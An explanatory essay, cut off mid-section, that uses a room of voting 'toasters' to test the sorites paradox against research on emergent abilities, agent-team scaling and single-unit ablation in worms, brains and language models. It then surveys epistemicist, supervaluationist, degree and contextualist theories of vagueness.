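Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score on a ten-step task from 0.35 to 0.90, and on a hundred-step task from nearly 0 to 0.37. Someone who saw only the hundred-step scores might conclude that the larger model had acquired a new ability, when it was only slightly more accurate at individual steps that the smaller model already did well.

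The voting toasters would produce the same illusion on a ten-question test that allows no wrong answers. A room of 11, which is 75% accurate on single questions, would pass 6% of the time, and a room of 101, which is 98% accurate, would pass 81% of the time. The only change between those sizes is that the majority becomes steadily more reliable.

The all-or-nothing score is still reasonable. A computer program with one wrong line may not run at all, and for its user the rise from 0.35 to 0.90 is a real improvement. But a jump in the score doesn't show that something equally abrupt happened inside the network. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, about 8% of the tasks with pronounced jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, kept them.

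### Training runs that succeed or fail

Some of what remains may come from chance. Training a large network is expensive, so researchers usually train one at each size and draw a line through the scores. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) instead trained 200 small networks at each size on the same addition problems. The networks differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They were trained on sums of lengths up to 35 and tested on sums of length 40, so a network could do well only with a method that extends to longer sums.

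At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that failed. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could therefore see a steady rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seed. A jump appears when one network comes from the failing cluster and the next size up comes from the successful one. As the networks grew, the most common score rose abruptly, but the share of networks that got at least 20% of the sums right rose gradually over most of the range of sizes.

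Zhao and colleagues also scored each network by its worst error on any single symbol of an answer, a continuous measure with no pass mark. The two clusters remained, so scoring does not explain them. Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both sides of the earlier dispute. The jumps are real for an individual network, which has either learned the method or not, but there is no particular size at which networks learn it.

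The distribution itself changed abruptly at one point. No run succeeded among the smallest networks, and then a cluster of successful runs appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two attention heads (components that work side by side within a layer) when they varied width. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. In a second task, counting from one number to another, single-layer networks never managed sequences longer than the ones they had practised, however wide the researchers made them. A signal passes through fewer stages in such a network, and adding units side by side did not make up for that. The arrangement of the units mattered as well as their number, as in the toaster circuit.

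More units sometimes made success less likely. Over part of the range, wider networks were worse at counting on average, though the average rose again at larger widths. Successful networks kept improving with width throughout, but fewer networks succeeded where the average fell. In a test of English grammar, networks with three layers scored around 70%, whereas most networks with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer networks tended to apply one rule consistently, and a few had learned the wrong one.

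Zhao and colleagues could not fully train a large model hundreds of times, so they made 80 copies of a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They reset the last layers of each copy to different random values, then trained the copies further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all scored about 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because most of each copy had already been trained and the clusters of scores largely reflect whether a copy had learned the answer format.

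The main consequence for the heap argument is that "a network of this size can add" may be neither true nor false in general. Of two networks with the same number of units, design and training examples, one can succeed while the other fails, just as two rooms of 101 toasters can have very different largest clusters. The number of units sets a probability of success. None of these experiments added one weight at a time, and the smallest change in depth was a whole layer, so they leave open whether a single weight ever determines if a particular network succeeds.

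### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and responding to the results. An agent is not a simple unit, because it can already do much of what a team of agents is supposed to do. Teams of agents are still useful for studying what happens as units are added, because researchers can change how many agents there are and how they are connected.

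In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, they worked under a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did some of both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. The results for teams with a coordinator varied widely between tasks.

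| Type of task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another searched the news and a third assessed the effect on the business. The planning tasks had little work that agents could share. To make a wall from a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and one to the crafting. It then used much of its budget on messages. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning, and the separate workers did worst, at 17.0%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds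 of team, using a team changed performance by −0.3%.

The separate workers did not vote, so their failure is not evidence against the jury theorem. Kim and colleagues note that other researchers have found that adding agents steadily improves results on tasks a model answers in a single step, because voting corrects errors. In a task with many steps, an early error can spoil the steps that follow.

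Most of this study compares one agent with a team, so it shows little about how performance changes as agents are added. In a smaller experiment that they call preliminary, Kim and colleagues tested 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents with two of Google's models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams that discussed the task peaked with fewer agents, and teams with a coordinator gained little beyond five.

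A plausible cause of the decline is that, with a fixed computing budget, each agent in a larger team had less left for its own reasoning. Across the different kinds of team, the number of turns the agents took grew faster than the number of agents. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. A larger budget might therefore raise the best number of agents.

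Kim and colleagues also report that using a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks of a given type. This pattern held in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task, but the equation behind the 45% figure explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, and the data come from only six sets of tasks. The number of agents had no statistically significant effect by itself. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains level off or reverse as teams grow, and notes that few have examined team size, coordination overhead and performance together.

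### Changing the test and leaving the system alone

Changing a test can often show whether a threshold belongs to the system or to the test. The jumps in the ten-step task belong to the test, because where they appear depends on how many steps the tester chose. A model passes half of the ten-step tasks if it gets each step right 93.3% of the time, but it needs 99.3% to pass half of the hundred-step tasks.

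In the mouse experiment, the figure of 14 neurons comes from reading the curve a tenth of the way up. Reading it at the halfway point would give 22 from the same data. The steepness of the curve doesn't depend on which point is chosen. It is a property of a mouse with that training under that kind of stimulation.

Gal and Kronauer tried defining an evacuation by different shares of the colony outside and different durations, and larger colonies still had higher thresholds. Their recordings suggest why the definition matters so little. At intermediate temperatures, the share of active ants varied widely around one half three to four minutes after the floor warmed up, but by the fifteenth minute most colonies had nearly all their ants active or nearly all at rest. Cut-offs of 60% and 90% would therefore classify most trials the same way at fifteen minutes, but not at three. The interactions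 between the ants produce this division, so the threshold is a property of the colony.

The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found pass the same check, because they remain under a continuous score. The minimum depth for addition is the closest these experiments come to a sharp cut-off in the number of units, although 200 failures at a given size show only that success is rare there, and a better training method might succeed. It is harder to say whether the best number of agents is a property of the team, because it depends on the team's model and arrangement but also on the computing budget, which the researchers set.

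A vague word also causes less trouble when systems divide into two groups in this way. If nearly every network either adds long sums well or fails at them, people can disagree about the exact meaning of "can add" and still agree about almost every network. The scores from the toasters' majority vote don't divide this way, so even a small change in the required score changes which rooms count as smart.

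## What removing a single unit does

The most direct way to test the tolerance premise is to remove one unit from a working system and measure what the system can still do. Researchers have done this with neurons in worms and weights in language models. In some systems, removing almost any single unit causes no measurable loss, while in others, removing one particular unit eliminates the capacity.

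### When one vote decides

A *pivotal unit* is a unit whose state or presence decides, given the rest, what the whole does. In the room of voting toasters, a toaster is pivotal on a question if the others split evenly, because its answer then becomes the majority's. With n and p as in the voting formula, the probability of this is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n − 1)/2).

The first factor counts the ways exactly half of the other toasters could be right, and the second is the probability of each way. For 101 toasters, the result is about 8% if p is 0.5 and about 1% if p is 0.6. More accurate toasters agree more often, so close votes are rarer and each toaster is pivotal less often.

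Removing one toaster from the room of 101 lowers the room's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points if the counter flips a coin to break ties. The verdict can change only on the 1% of questions on which the remaining 100 toasters split evenly. On those questions, the missing toaster would have been right 60% of the time and the coin is right 50% of the time, so the room loses a tenth of that 1%. Removing a second toaster then doesn't lower accuracy any further, for the same reason that adding even-numbered toasters didn't raise it.

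These losses still add up to the whole fall from 98% accuracy to 60%, because they grow as the room empties.

| Toasters in the room | Majority right | Cost of removing the next two |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 98% | 0.1 points |
| 51 | 93% | 0.4 points |
| 21 | 83% | 1.2 points |
| 11 | 75% | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 65% | 4.8 points |

In the full room, the vote is 51 to 50 on about 2% of questions, and each of the 51 toasters in the majority is then pivotal, meaning that changing its answer would change the verdict. On the other 98% of questions, no toaster is pivotal. The toasters' answers still matter on those questions, because the verdict consists entirely of them.

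### From one removal to many

Removing all the units can matter even when removing any one of them doesn't. Suppose two cables connect the counter to a display, and either cable is enough. Cutting either one alone has no effect, but cutting both leaves the display blank. Engineers call this *redundancy*, meaning that the system has spare units that can do the same job. An experimenter who cuts one cable, repairs it and then cuts the other would find no effect either time, and might wrongly conclude that the display needs no cables.

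The downward sorites argument doesn't contain this mistake, because its premise covers every step, including the step from one cable to none. For the cables, that last step makes the premise false. But the experimenter has evidence for only one step. If each toaster is removed in turn from a room of a million and put back before the next is tested, every test is of the step from 1,000,000 toasters to 999,999, and all the later steps remain untested.

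Systems that lose units can fail in at least three ways. In a *gradual decline*, each removal weakens the capacity a little, as in the voting room. A system with a *reserve* loses nothing measurable at first and then fails steeply, as a display with ten cables would when someone cut the tenth. A system has a *single point of failure* if losing one particular unit ends the capacity at once. The counter is a single point of failure in the voting room. So is each of the four toasters in the circuit that detects whether two inputs differ, because no toaster has a spare.

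The same room can fail in any of these ways, depending on the order of removal. Removing the counter first stops the verdicts entirely, however many toasters remain, while removing the toasters first makes the verdicts slowly get worse. How many units the system can lose therefore depends on which units are removed and in what order.

### Sharing the credit among units

The order of removal also makes it hard to say how much each unit contributes. Take the counter and its two cables as three units, with a score of 1 if the display works and 0 if it doesn't. If the counter is removed first, the score falls to 0, so the counter appears to contribute everything and the cables nothing. If one cable is removed first, the score stays at 1, but the other cable then appears essential because removing it lowers the score to 0.

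The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order. The calculation adds the units one at a time, notes how much the score rises when each unit arrives, and takes the average of those rises. In symbols, if v(S) is the score of a set of units S, the share of unit i is

(1/n!) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all n! orders,

where S is the set of units that arrived before i. The three units can arrive in six orders.

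| Order of arrival | Unit that makes the display work |
|---|---|
| Counter, cable 1, cable 2 | Cable 1 |
| Counter, cable 2, cable 1 | Cable 2 |
| Cable 1, counter, cable 2 | Counter |
| Cable 2, counter, cable 1 | Counter |
| Cable 1, cable 2, counter | Counter |
| Cable 2, cable 1, counter | Counter |

The counter gets 4/6 of the credit and each cable gets 1/6. These shares add up to the score of the whole system, but the losses from single removals often don't. In the voting room, the 101 toasters together improve on a coin flip by about 48 percentage points. They are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of about 0.47 points, more than four times what the full room loses when one toaster is removed.

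In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) questioned whether removing one part at a time was adequate even for simple neuronal systems. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) turned the Shapley value into a method for analysing lesions, meaning damage to parts of a nervous system. Researchers disable many combinations of parts, measure performance each time, and calculate each part's contribution. Keinan and colleagues applied the method to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and to experiments that temporarily switched off areas of cats' brains by cooling them.

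The main practical difficulty is that n parts have 2^n combinations. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 brain areas, far too many to observe every combination. Researchers therefore estimate the missing results from the ones they have.

A unit's share also doesn't show whether the unit is indispensable. Suppose a display has one main cable and two thin backup cables that work only as a pair. The main cable's share is again 4/6 and each backup's is 1/6, but this display still works after losing any one cable, whereas the earlier display could not work without its counter.

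### Neurons with and without spares

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the easiest animal for testing what the loss of a single neuron does. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify each one by its position and ancestry, so they can remove the same neuron from many worms. According to *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons*, the usual method is to focus a laser on the neuron's nucleus, which kills the cell and leaves its neighbours intact.

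Losing one type of neuron can abolish one behaviour. Worms normally react to a harsh touch, but they stop doing so without a type of neuron called PVD. The link is so dependable that *Behavioral response of Caenorhabditis elegans to localized thermal stimuli* used the missing reaction, together with the disappearance of a fluorescent marker, to confirm that the laser had destroyed PVD. Losing PVD does not disable the worm in general, and the experimenters wanted worms without it to study how they react to heat.

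Other behaviours depend on several types of neuron. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) used the Shapley method to reanalyse Bargmann and Horvitz's laser experiments on how worms find chemicals that attract them. The data covered eight pairs of sensory neurons and 31 of the 256 possible combinations of intact and destroyed pairs. Kaufman and colleagues estimated the results for the rest with a statistical model that explained 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical.

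A pair of neurons called ASE had the largest share of the credit for all four chemicals analysed, though the eight pairs shared the credit more evenly for serotonin than for the others. The ASH pair had a negative share, so worms would on average be better at finding the chemicals without it. Other experiments show that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances, so a worm without it would be worse at avoiding them. Unlike removing a grain of wheat from a heap, removing a unit can therefore improve one capacity while damaging another.

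Parkinson's disease involves a much larger population of similar cells. It kills neurons in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain. These neurons supply other areas with dopamine, a chemical needed for controlling movement. The typical movement problems appear only after a large share of them has died. *Levodopa treatment*, a review of the main drug for the disease, estimates that 30% to 70% have been lost when symptoms begin, and suggests that healthy young people have more dopamine than ordinary movement requires.

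Many reviews say symptoms begin when 50% of the neurons have been lost, but *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons* points out that the detailed autopsy studies put the figure nearer 30%. *Predominance of Ferroptotic Cell Death Mechanisms in Substantia Nigra Neurodegeneration* gives a newer estimate of about 40% at diagnosis, based on the brains of 23 patients and 12 people of similar age without the disease. All these figures are extrapolated backwards from people who had already died. In the newer study, the loss of neurons was not significantly associated with how long the patients had been ill, so extrapolating back to diagnosis is very uncertain.

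Brain scans of living patients avoid the extrapolation, but they measure damage indirectly, through the activity of a protein that carries dopamine back into nerve endings. *Striatal Dopamine Loss in Early Parkinson's Disease*, a systematic review, finds that patients have lost 35% to 45% of this activity early in the disease. Even this figure may overstate the damage, because surviving cells produce less of the protein.

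The disease therefore shows that the brain has some reserve, but the evidence doesn't identify a particular neuron whose death makes someone ill. Another review, *Parkinson’s Disease*, notes that some changes in movement appear several years before the classic symptoms, and that the brain seems able to compensate for some loss of dopamine. It also reports that healthy people lose about 5% to 10% of these neurons per decade. The recorded onset of symptoms depends partly on what a patient or doctor notices, so the "30%" or "40%" describes a group of patients rather than a fixed threshold for every brain.

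### One weight among billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to write. Deleting the weight raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. A perplexity of 10 is roughly as bad as choosing at random among ten equally likely words.

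In Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, removing one weight makes the model produce gibberish. Apple's *The “Super Weight”*, a summary of the research, adds that deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did little harm. This weight produces an extreme value early in the network, and later layers receive the value almost unchanged whatever the input. One effect of the value is to keep down the probability of common words that carry little meaning. Without it, their probability rises sharply.

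The tolerance premise is therefore false for Llama-7B, which can write with all its weights but produces gibberish without one of them. Gibberish is not a borderline case of writing, so disputing the meaning of "write" can't make the premise true.

Later work confirmed the effect in some models but did not find it in others. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. Deleting one weight from Mistral-7B reduced its score on a set of four-option questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve. In five other models, they deleted the two largest weights they found, with almost no effect. Those models may still have a decisive weight, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues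 had instead searched for extreme values in the signals inside the network.

Some models instead depend on a group of units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for small sets of artificial neurons that are jointly indispensable, and found sets of 3 to 45. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect from deleting two weights, silencing 11 neurons raised perplexity from about 12 to about 400. Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical neurons in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

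| Neurons silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.5 at most |
| Any two | 19.7 at most |
| Any three | 24.9 at most |
| All four | about 1,600,000 |

Each of the four looks nearly useless when silenced alone, just as each of the two cables did. In three much larger models, by contrast, silencing randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity gradually.

Silencing a neuron, however, can do more harm than removing it. Qin and colleagues set the neuron's output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and may not be neutral for the network. Researchers can instead replace a neuron's output with its average. Qin and colleagues compared zero with other ways of scaling the outputs and chose it because it did the most damage, so the collapse they found may be worse than a gentler method would cause.

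Whether a removal destroys a model also depends on which capacity is measured. Some language models send each piece of text through only a few of many blocks, called experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on five difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, whereas removing experts at random left it at 75.5%. But its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. Subramanian and colleagues found the reverse when they deleted two weights from OLMo-7B. Its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, while its score on the four-option questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

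Mixture-of-experts models may differ in whether they have a decisive weight, one they need to write coherently. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), an informal test for the company Ceramic AI, found that Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently without its few candidate weights, but three other such models continued. Wesel suggests that training that spreads work evenly across experts prevents any weight from becoming indispensable. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the search may have missed decisive weights elsewhere in the three models.

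### A decisive part without a decisive number

The position of a decisive part seems to depend largely on chance during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied the extreme values that decisive weights help to produce. They compared three versions of one model that differed only in random seed, and the three channels (positions in the network's internal signal) with the largest values were entirely different in each. In the version they followed most closely, the final top three channels already had the largest values by about step 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, and they stayed on top.

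The tendency to form extreme values is harder to remove. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an experiment that gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers, in the hope that extreme values would no longer be needed. The extreme values reappeared inside that channel. However, McClendon and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who used a different training procedure to produce a model of 1.4 billion weights without the usual extreme values. This doesn't establish that Park's model has no decisive weight, because the result concerns extreme values and not the deletion of weights.

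A decisive part also doesn't have to be where the capacity resides. A computer can't add without its power switch, but the switch doesn't do the addition. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the decisive weights and others selected with them in a small model, its accuracy on the four-option questions fell from 60.7% to about 25%. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64.2%, although they tried this only once.

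Language models also show how much the order of removal matters. Subramanian and colleagues describe work by Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), who removed the smallest weights first and found that models could lose 30% to 50% of their weights before performance collapsed. If a decisive weight is removed first, performance collapses immediately. The method in *PIP* (2025), which is meant to keep the most important layers, produced a decline that started slowly and then accelerated. The perplexity of the model OPT-6.7B rose from 13.2 to 15.6 with 12.5% of the model removed, to 19.8 with 21.9% removed, and to 35.3 with 31.2% removed.

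Llama-7B's failure after one deletion doesn't mean that a model needs seven billion weights to write. OPT-1.3B, with less than a fifth as many, predicts ordinary text reasonably well, and Llama-7B still writes after losing thousands of less important weights. The deletion shows a sharp cut-off in one series of removals from one model. Another series from the same model would have its cut-off elsewhere, or might show a long decline with no obvious cut-off.

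The voting room is a system of the last sort. Until only one toaster is left, no removal lowers its performance by as much as five percentage points. We can calculate each loss exactly, but we can't tell from those figures which removal, if any, makes a smart room stop being smart.

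## What theories of vagueness say about the missing number

Philosophers disagree about whether a room becomes smart at an exact number of toasters, and about which part of the sorites argument is wrong.

We can compare their theories using 1,000 rooms, where room n contains n toasters. An engineer has wired the rooms so that each extra toaster lets a room solve one more problem from a varied list of 1,000. Room 1 solves one problem and isn't smart. Room 1,000 solves them all and, we can assume, is smart. Room 500 solves half of them, and well-informed people hesitate to say whether it is smart. Everyone knows every room's score, so nobody can avoid the puzzle by supposing that one toaster causes a hidden jump in what the room does.

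The tolerance premise for this series breaks down into 999 single-step premises, from "if room 1 is not smart, room 2 is not smart" to "if room 999 is not smart, room 1,000 is not smart".

### An exact number that nobody can know

*Epistemicists* hold that exactly one of the 999 premises is false. Some room, perhaps room 487, is the first smart one, and the room before it isn't smart even though it solves only one problem fewer. Room 500 is therefore either smart or not smart, but nobody can know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the paradox traces this view to the Stoic Chrysippus in the third century BC. Its best-known modern defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The view's main attraction is that it preserves ordinary logic, including the principle that every statement is either true or false.

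Williamson explains our ignorance with a *margin-for-error principle*. When knowledge is inexact, a person knows that something has a property only if things very slightly different from it have the property too. Suppose someone judges by eye that a crowd contains at least 5,000 people. If it contains exactly 5,000, the judgement is right only by luck, because the observer would have made the same judgement about 4,999. The observer can know that there are at least 5,000 people only if the crowd is comfortably larger than that.

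For the toasters, the principle is that if someone knows room n + 1 is smart, then room n is smart. Suppose room 487 is the first smart room. Then nobody knows it is smart, because if anyone did, room 486 would be smart too. So nobody can know that the boundary is at 487, and the same reasoning applies wherever the boundary is. People can still know that room 900 is smart.

Unlike the observer of the crowd, people in this example know exactly how many toasters each room contains, but their knowledge of the word "smart" is inexact. Williamson thinks that the word's boundary depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it, and nobody can survey those dispositions or work out which boundary they produce. If speakers had used the word slightly differently, the boundary might have been at 488, and someone who guessed 487 would probably still have guessed 487.

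The main problem with this theory is that it is hard to see what could make 487 the right number, since nobody uses "smart" as if one toaster mattered. Williamson replies that a word's meaning can depend entirely on its use even if nobody can calculate the meaning from the use, and that rival theorists can't do the calculation either. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a formula. But speakers seem as reluctant to call room 500 smart as to call it not smart, so their use of the word doesn't appear to favour either answer. Williamson responds that truth and falsity aren't symmetrical, because a statement is false if use doesn't make it true. Room 500 would then be not smart, and anyone who knew that use was evenly balanced could apparently work this out. Epistemicists therefore have to add that nobody can know exactly where the balance lies.

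Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, object that we should be able to find a real boundary. Suppose that one person always gives the same verdict on the same room, and never calls a room smart while refusing to call a larger one smart. Ten questions would find where that person's verdict changes, because each question can halve the remaining range by asking about the room in the middle. An epistemicist can answer that this finds only where one speaker switches, and that the speaker may be wrong about which rooms are smart. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov don't see what would make such a verdict wrong. They compare the boundary to the name of a newborn child, who will eventually have a name even though no name is correct yet. The comparison is persuasive for a word like "smart", but it doesn't refute epistemicism, because it assumes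 that the way people use the word hasn't already fixed the boundary.

### True wherever the line goes

*Supervaluationists* think that the way people use the word "smart" has left the number open. Kit Fine, who wrote the classic statement of the theory in 1975, described vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" (quoted in Dinis 2017, *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*). Speakers have settled that room 1 isn't smart and that room 1,000 is, but not what to say about room 500.

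There are many ways to complete the meaning of "smart" by drawing an exact line, and each is called a *sharpening*. An acceptable sharpening must classify the clear cases correctly, and if it counts a room as smart, it must also count every larger room in the series as smart. Supervaluationists call a statement true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. Suppose for simplicity that there are only three acceptable sharpenings, on which the first smart room is room 400, room 500 or room 600.

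| Statement | First smart room is 400 | First smart room is 500 | First smart room is 600 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 900 is smart | True | True | True | True |
| Room 500 is smart | True | True | False | Neither |
| Room 500 is smart or it is not | True | True | True | True |
| Room 500 is the first smart room | False | True | False | Neither |
| Some room is the first smart room | True | True | True | True |

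The tolerance premise is false, because every sharpening draws a line somewhere. But none of the 999 separate premises is false, because the sharpenings don't all draw the line in the same place. Most of the premises are true, and the few that are false on some sharpenings and true on others are neither true nor false.

Supervaluationists deny that the last line of the table commits them to epistemicism. They accept that some room is the first smart room, which sounds like a sharp cut-off, but they distinguish "it is true that some room is the first" from "there is some room of which it is true that it is the first". The first claim doesn't imply the second, and only the second would give "smart" a sharp boundary. A lottery offers a rough comparison. Before the draw, the rules guarantee that some ticket will win, but they don't determine which one.

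This reply implies that a statement of the form "A or B" can be true when neither A nor B is true, and that "some room is the first" can be true when "this room is the first" is not true of any room. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, whose criticism Dinis summarises, accept the mathematics but argue that the theory violates basic principles about the meanings of "or" and "some". Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, replies that its oddities are worth accepting because it does better overall than its rivals. This seems reasonable for the toasters, because anyone who believes that speakers have left the boundary open has to give up something, and the oddities arise only for statements about rooms in the disputed range.

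### Small losses of truth

*Degree theorists* think that "room n is smart" becomes gradually truer as n increases. Let its degree of truth be (n − 1)/999, which is 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 1,000. Room 500 is then smart to degree 0.4995, or about half. If A has degree a and B has degree b, a standard rule gives "if A, then B" the degree

min(1, 1 − a + b).

A conditional "if A, then B" is therefore completely true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it falls short of complete truth by the difference between them. "Room n + 1 is not smart" is always 1/999 less true than "room n is not smart", so every premise is true to degree 998/999, or about 0.999.

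Each step of the argument can lose only that much truth, but there are 999 steps. "Room 1 is not smart" has degree 1, "room 2 is not smart" has degree 0.999, and "room 101 is not smart" has degree 0.9. By room 1,000 the degree is 0. An argument can therefore lead from complete truth to complete falsehood even though each premise is almost completely true.

Whether all 999 premises are true together depends on how one reads "and". Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov give the two usual rules. Under the first, a combined statement is as true as its least true part, so the whole set is true to degree 0.999. The second rule starts at 1 and subtracts the amount by which each part falls short of full truth, stopping at 0. Each of the 999 premises falls short by 1/999, so the whole set is true to degree 0. The second rule may explain why the tolerance premise is so tempting, because people check it one step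 at a time and can't see from any single step how much truth the whole argument has lost.

Degree theorists disagree about what is wrong with the toaster argument. If an argument is valid whenever completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion, the argument is valid and the problem is in its premises. Kenton Machina proposed a stricter test, which requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. The argument fails this test because its conclusion is true to degree 0 and its least true premise to degree 0.999.

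The theory's main weakness is that it assigns exact degrees. It isn't clear what would make room 500 smart to degree 0.4995 and not 0.52, and an exact degree looks as arbitrary as an exact boundary. "Smart" also has several dimensions. If one room solves all the arithmetic problems and another of the same size solves all the language problems, there may be no fact about which is smarter. Nicholas Smith replies by allowing many acceptable assignments of degrees, so that nobody has to defend one number. This combines degrees with sharpenings, and it inherits some of the difficulty of deciding what counts as acceptable.

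Another problem is that if "and" takes the lower of two degrees, "Room 500 is smart and room 500 is not smart" is about half true, although it contradicts itself. Dorothy Edgington avoids this by making degrees of truth combine as probabilities do, so a contradiction always has degree 0. But then the degree of a compound statement no longer depends only on the degrees of its parts, so the rules lose some of the simplicity that made them attractive.

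### A boundary that moves as people judge

A person who walks through the series from room 1,000 down to room 1 has to stop saying "smart" somewhere. *Contextualists* try to explain how the person can do this without ever noticing a boundary. They think the boundary of a vague word shifts with the circumstances of its use, including the verdicts the speaker has just given.

Diana Raffman proposed a detailed version in 1994. Suppose the walker calls room 520 smart and then calls room 519 not smart. Raffman suggests that the walker's readiness to use the word changes at that moment for the earlier rooms too, so that the walker would now call room 520 and several rooms above it not smart. The verdict has switched, but at no single moment would the walker call room 520 smart and room 519 not smart. Room 500 may be smart in one context and not in another, but in any fixed context the tolerance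 premise is false. It seems true because whenever people judge two neighbouring rooms together, they give both the same verdict.

Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, illustrate this flexibility with ages. People will call someone aged exactly 65 old when comparing them with someone a day older, but middle-aged when comparing them with someone a day younger. Stewart Shapiro developed another contextualist theory in a 2006 book, using a variant of supervaluationist logic to track how verdicts change during a conversation.

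Critics object that the paradox concerns the rooms, not what speakers do. Even if no one walks through the series, the 999 premises still lead from room 1 to room 1,000. Jason Stanley adds a version meant to keep the meaning of "smart" fixed: "if that room is smart, then that one is too, and if that one is, then the next one is", and so on. The later clauses don't repeat "smart", so they seem to take its meaning from the first clause. Raffman answers with "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", where "big" appears only once but is applied by a different standard to each animal. Her example shows that the standard can shift in such sentences, but it doesn't explain what the premises mean when nobody is judging the rooms.

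Raffman has since moved away from contextualism. In her later theory, a vague word has several permissible stopping places even within one context. For example, a competent speaker going down a series of ballerinas' ages can stop applying "old" at either 33 or 32 without making a mistake. "Room 500 is smart" is then true on some permissible ways of using "smart" and false on others. Each way of using it has a first smart room, so the tolerance premise is false on all of them. This answers the objection about fixed contexts but still doesn't give a single verdict on room 500.

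A moving boundary could also help epistemicists. Baumgaertner, in *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, describes a simple system that classifies people as middle-aged. It stores the ages 40, 47 and 50, and accepts anyone within five years of that range, from 35 to 55. When it accepts someone aged 53, it adds 53 to its list, and the upper limit rises to 58. The system has a sharp boundary at every moment, but testing ages near the boundary can move it. Baumgaertner proves that a system of this kind can't locate its own boundary beyond a limited precision. If people classify things in a similar way, their failure to find a boundary is poor evidence that there isn't one, though it isn't evidence for one either.

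### Judging a series in both directions

Experimenters can test whether order affects people's verdicts by showing them a graded series in one direction and then the other. Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) did this in *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, using coloured squares that ran from green to blue or from yellow to orange. They were looking for *hysteresis*, in which the first category persists, so that someone who starts with green squares would keep saying "green" further into the series than someone who starts with blue ones.

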